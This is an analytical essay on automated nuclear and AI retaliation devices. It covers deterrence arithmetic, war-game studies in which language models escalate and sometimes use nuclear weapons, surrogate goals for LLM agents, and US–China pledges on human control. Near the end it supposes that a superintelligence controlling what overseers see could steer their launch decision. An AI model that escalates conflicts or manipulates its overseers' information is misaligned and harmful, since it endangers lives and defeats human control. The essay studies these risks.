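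The device may also reassure its owner, much as Perimeter could let Soviet leaders wait rather than launch on a doubtful warning. This is a strong argument for assured retaliation but a weaker one for automation, because hidden submarines with human crews provide much of the same reassurance as long as orders can reach them.

The calming effect also begins only once the device works, but the rival is tempted to attack it before then. The device does not protect the rival's own weapons, either. The rival may worry that the owner now feels safe enough to attack, and build a device of its own.

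With two devices, the reduction in attacks has to outweigh a larger accident risk. In the earlier example, a single device cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.05% and had a 0.1% yearly chance of a false trigger. It reduced expected harm as long as a firing was less than about 3.3 times as bad as an ordinary war (0.5 ÷ 0.15). If two linked devices reduce attacks by the same amount, the accident risk doubles to 0.2% and the limit falls to 2 (0.5 ÷ 0.25). Linked devices can therefore reduce expected harm if they fire ordinary arsenals and rarely misfire, but a larger payload soon makes them worse than having none.

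### War games with language models

No one has observed two automated deterrents facing each other in a crisis, but researchers have run simulations in which language models control imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) found that all five models tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

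For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 war games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

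Some of the results resemble the dangers that rival devices would pose. In every game about a shift in power, models reasoned that they should act before an opportunity closed. Payne's program also occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one, without telling the opponent it was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases the model had chosen a less extreme move.

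League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players avoided war in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that a game's objectives matter more than the models' dispositions. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

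Larger tests also show that the set-up matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The paper also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

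Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended war games are useful for finding failures in AI systems that influence decisions, but cannot show that such systems are safe. The games also test choices made during a crisis, not fixed triggers such as a machine that counts explosions, which would not be affected by reputation, deadlines or a switch to Japanese. The results are more relevant to AI systems that might advise leaders before a device is active, or judge whether an attack has happened. Inconsistent answers would be a serious problem in those roles, because one wrong answer is enough to cause a false trigger.

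## Designs that deter with less danger

An owner that fears accidents and chain reactions can make its device less dangerous without giving it up. It could shrink the payload, delay firing, leave the decision to someone who survives the attack, or make retaliation likely instead of certain. The main things to compare are how much deterrence each change keeps, how much harm an error would do, and who could stop the device.

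The table uses illustrative figures. The full payload does 100 units of damage and has a 90% chance of surviving a first strike. The attacker keeps its prize even if it suffers retaliation, so it attacks only if the prize is worth more than the damage it expects. The trigger wrongly detects an attack on average once every 1,000 years.

| Design | Prize that would justify an attack | Expected harm from false triggers each year | Who can stop it |
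|---|---|---|---|
| Fires the full payload at once | 90 | 0.1 | Nobody |
| Fires a payload one-fifth the size | 18 | 0.02 | Nobody |
| Waits a day and accepts a recall code | 70 | 0.001 | Whoever has the code |
| Leaves the decision to a survivor | 45 | 0.025 | The survivor |
| Fires one time in five | 18 | 0.02 | Nobody |

The row for the recall code assumes that a rival would spend the extra day hunting for the weapons, which lowers the weapons' chance of surviving to 70%, and that the owner would cancel 99 of every 100 false alarms in time. The survivor would retaliate after half of real attacks and a quarter of false alarms.

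### Changing the payload, the timing or the decision

A smaller payload reduces the harm from every kind of error, including unforeseen ones. It may also be too small to set off a rival's device. But a rival that stands to gain more than 18 would attack, and it could prepare by duplicating whatever the payload threatens. If the device can destroy all ten of the rival's chip factories and the rival builds ten more elsewhere, retaliation would leave the rival with half its factories instead of none. To target the new factories, the owner would have to update the device, which would make it easier to tamper with. A payload aimed at one country must also identify the attacker correctly.

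A recall code works well against false alarms, because in peacetime the owner is alive and has time to check. But after a real attack, the rival could escape retaliation by stealing the code, capturing the people who hold it or offering them a deal.

Splitting the code reduces this danger. Suppose ten officials each hold one part, and any six parts can cancel the retaliation. If each official can be reached 95% of the time in peacetime, at least six will almost always be available to respond to a false alarm. If an attack has an 80% chance of killing each official, the chance that at least six survive is only about 0.6%. The split code is therefore close to an ideal override, which would work only if there had been no attack. A rival could still defeat it by disabling the country's weapons without harming the officials, then forcing or persuading them to cancel.

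The survivor who decides whether to retaliate might be a submarine commander with a letter of last resort, or a copy of a superintelligence hidden far from the original. Either could notice mistakes that a fixed rule would miss. The rival could try to convince the survivor that someone else attacked, or threaten to kill the remaining population if the survivor retaliates. If the rival had stolen the hidden copy's code, it could run the code to test these approaches thousands of times and use the most effective one.

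Having more survivors who could retaliate would make both retaliation and mistakes more likely. If each had an independent 50% chance of retaliating after a real attack, having three instead of one would raise the chance of retaliation from 50% to 88%. If each also had an independent 25% chance of acting on a false alarm, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 25% to 58%.

### Threats that leave something to chance

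A rival that cannot predict the survivor's decision faces a gamble. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained how such a gamble can deter when a threat of certain retaliation would be too dangerous or too hard to believe. He called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance".

In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has little reason to believe that the driver would crash on purpose, but the driver can press the accelerator to the floor. This creates a real risk of a crash that neither of them fully controls. The hitchhiker can end that risk by giving up the gun, but they may crash before he does.

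A retaliatory device could instead fire at random, on only a fraction of triggers. In the game between A and B, as in the bluffing example, A holds back if it thinks retaliation is more than about 9% likely. B could therefore set the device to fire on one trigger in five, and A would still expect to lose by attacking. If false triggers occur on average once in 1,000 years, this setting lowers the chance that the device fires by mistake within a century from 9.5% to 2%.

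The lottery also helps if deterrence fails. Schelling listed several ways this could happen: the threatener may misjudge what the enemy wants, or the enemy may not understand the threat or be unable to control its own commanders. Any of these failures would lead to full retaliation if the threat were certain to be carried out, but a lottery can reduce that chance to one in five.

Low odds of retaliation might not deter a rival with more to gain. If A stood to gain 1,000, and retaliation would leave it without the prize and 100 worse off, the device would have to fire at least 91% of the time to deter it. If superintelligences were competing for all the resources within reach, the device might have to be almost certain to fire, which would remove most of the lottery's advantage.

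The draw also has to happen after the attack and use randomness that nobody can predict. If the device made its choice in advance, a spy could learn when it was safe to attack. Schelling observed that a government can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control. A device might avoid this problem, because a rival could read the exact odds in its program.

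Schelling also showed that, in his simple model, firing a payload one time in five is equivalent to always firing one a fifth of the size, so the two have the same figures in the table. The equivalence fails for a doomsday payload because survivors could rebuild if a fifth of humanity died, whereas a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is a one-in-five chance of having no future. A lottery therefore makes most sense when the owner cannot make the payload smaller.

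### Ruling out a first strike by the owner

Even a safer device may frighten a rival, which might think the owner now feels protected enough to attack. Patell and Guest discuss three ways for the United States to show that it would not strike first, though other countries could use them too. They stress that all three are speculative and that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today.

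An active shield, an idea traced to the engineer Eric Drexler in 1987, is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. It needs a trigger much like that of a retaliatory device, but detecting an attack could unlock the weapon and leave a person to decide whether to use it. A false alarm would then unlock the weapon without firing it. This is much safer, but it brings back the problem that survivors may not want to retaliate.

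According to Patell and Guest, rivals would have to be confident that the weapons were active shields, and that nobody could remove the locks or build replacement weapons without locks. The shields would also have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal, because the owner could otherwise attack with its other weapons. Neither the owner nor the rival should be able to deceive the sensors by faking an attack or hiding one.

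Automatic degradation locks or destroys some of its owner's assets as punishment if the owner strikes first. For example, a switch could cut the power to important US military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The automated retaliation hits the owner instead of a rival, and an error would probably kill far fewer people. But a rival could fake evidence of a first strike to cripple the United States just before attacking it.

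Patell and Guest find it unclear whether anyone should be able to cancel the punishment. A very powerful owner may find a way to cancel it after attacking, but if nobody can cancel it, a false alarm could be disastrous. The parties would also have to agree on how severe the punishment should be and how long it should last. The owner might also build new systems outside the scheme. Building them could trigger the punishment too, but this would require detecting secret projects.

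The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a party to the deal formally complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China rejected the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty may depend on other governments to enforce it.

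Escrow means giving valuable assets to a third party, which returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. A mistaken seizure would cost property instead of lives, and the third party could reverse it. Patell and Guest see three main difficulties:

- **When to return the assets.** A state could wait until it gets them back and then attack. One solution is to keep computer chips abroad indefinitely, where the owner can use them remotely but the host country can seize or destroy them.
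- **How much to deposit.** A sum that seems huge today may seem trivial after rapid growth. If the economy grew tenfold, a deposit worth 3% of a year's national income would be worth only 0.3%.
- **How to stop theft.** A state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might simply take the assets back. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the state would have to strike both the rival and the host at once.

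### Aiming threats at something that matters less

Another approach is to keep a threat's bargaining power but make carrying it out less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties deal with each other that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have behaved without it. The parties don't need to agree on what would otherwise have happened or on what would be fair.

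In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether its army should claim the desert or only defend its existing borders. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bobbesia claims the desert | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
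| Aliceland claims the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither parliament knows what the commissions will do, and war is possible. So the parliaments give them new instructions. The commissions may send only unarmed leaders to claim the desert, but they must treat a clash between two such claims as though it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both claim the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

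Each instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives a matching one, because an armed country could otherwise invade an unarmed one. The argument also assumes that the commissions never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions fairly undemanding, but note that the first becomes implausible if the commissions can make commitments of their own.

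A surrogate goal applies the same idea to a single agent. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann later named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the added goal to a "honeypot" that attracts threats.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

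Researchers used 101 scenarios to test four ways of getting older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. Simply describing this surrogate goal to the model worked badly. A better method used three steps: detecting a threat to burn money, translating it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and asking the model to respond to the translation without telling it about the surrogate goal. Training the model on examples worked about as well as the three-step method for such threats, but had more side effects in other situations. The results show that developers can give an AI system a rough surrogate goal, but they are weak evidence about superintelligences, because the models could only give in or refuse and nobody was trying to exploit them.

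### Replacing the doomsday device

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, applies the idea to a doomsday device. In its example, two agents, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger the device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so the device fires.

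The two agents could instead submit programs that make the same demands but add a clause saying that if both programs contain it and their demands clash, the agents will fight for control without the device. The conflict may still be terrible, but both prefer it to the doomsday device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this construction renegotiation. The agents could go further and accept the result of a simulated war. The Center finds a historical precedent for this in single combat.

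Payments can also take the place of destruction. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, in which a crash costs each driver 9 and every other outcome is worth 6 to the two drivers together. It works as follows:

1. The drivers agree to make their choices on paper.
2. If both write "dare", they do not crash. They choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay an outsider 24, so that each still ends up with −9.
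3. If they write anything else, each gets the usual payoff.
4. Before they choose, they sell the outsider the right to any such payment and split the price.

Daring is as risky for each driver as before, so they should play the same way, but nobody crashes and each gets a share of the price paid for the right to collect the forfeits. If each driver would dare one time in six, both would dare once in 36 games, so the right to collect a total forfeit of 24 would be worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Superintelligences could forfeit energy or computing power to a third party instead of destroying each other's. They would still need some way to make the loser hand over the forfeit.

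### When the substitute fails

A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes the agent holds it and it also binds the people the agent serves. Suppose A's superintelligence adopts a surrogate goal, and B aims its retaliation at that goal instead of at A's cities. If A's government can override the superintelligence, it can order an attack knowing that retaliation would harm nothing the government cares about, so B would have given up its deterrent by changing targets.

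A safer conflict may also encourage bolder demands. An agent that would have asked for 50% when failure meant a doomsday device might ask for 60% when failure means a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects other agents to foresee this and refuse to take part unless they can verify that doing so won't raise the demands they face. The risk also depends on when the demands are set. An agent that sets them after adopting a surrogate goal has reason to be moderate, because it still cares about the threats they may provoke. Someone who sets them beforehand has less reason, knowing that the surrogate goal will absorb those threats.

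Threatening the substitute must also be as attractive to the threatener as threatening the original target. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that only the threatener may know how much carrying out each threat would harm it, for instance by damaging its reputation. If carrying out threats against the substitute would harm it more, the threatener will keep threatening the original target, and if it would harm it less, the threatener may make more threats than before.

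Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games in each of seven sizes and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because they can shift the gains from one side to the other.

A fixed retaliatory device could rule out all these schemes. If the device is programmed only to destroy cities in response to an attack, it cannot accept a payment or a simulated defeat instead, and by design nobody can reprogram it. The Center worries about such hasty commitments and about well-meant safety rules. For instance, a rule that an AI system may not change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve.

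These methods work best when each side wants something from the other. An attacker that wants to eliminate its rival has no demand to make, and it gains nothing from a simulated victory unless the loser actually submits. Safe Pareto improvements therefore seem more promising against extortion and conflicting commitments than against a surprise attack.

### Agreements to keep humans in control

Governments have so far tried a simpler safeguard, promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's account of the meeting.

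The following month, the annual American defence law included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The law set no penalty for violating this policy. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

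Donald Trump and Xi reportedly reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement after returning from the meeting (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

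The reported understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but may require less, because someone who turns a key whenever a computer recommends it is involved in the decision without really controlling it. None of these commitments provides for inspections, and a hidden automatic mode would be very hard to rule out. Russia, which has Perimeter, is not a party to either understanding between the United States and China.

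Still, a country with submarines that can survive a first strike gives up little by making the promise, and the promise makes it more awkward to build an automatic system openly. The promise is much harder to make for a country that fears decapitation, because it may want its enemy to believe that no human could prevent retaliation.

### What would replace human control?

If the parties were superintelligences serving governments, people could still hold part of a recall code or decide whether to fire a weapon that an active shield had unlocked. A device that can survive an attack can wait for them to decide. But people might be unable to judge the evidence, and a superintelligence that controlled what they saw could probably get the decision it wanted.

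Superintelligences that served no humans would need some other independent check, such as a second AI system with its own sensors and the power to block a launch. If the main trigger made a mistake once in 1,000 years and the second system caught 99% of mistakes, the device would fire by accident once in 100,000 years. But if the second system missed half of the mistakes, for example because both systems had learned from the same data, the device would fire about once in 2,000 years. A copy of the main system would therefore be a poor check.

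To keep the threat credible, the second system should determine only whether an attack has happened, and it would have to be hard for the rival to corrupt or bargain with.

The rival could also help prevent mistakes. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. During a false alarm, a superintelligence could use such a channel to show that it had not attacked. A guilty rival would also claim to be innocent, so the suspect would need evidence that an attacker could not easily produce, such as readings from sensors that the device's owner had installed in the suspect's missile silos. Those readings could show that the known missiles had not moved, but they would not cover weapons hidden elsewhere.
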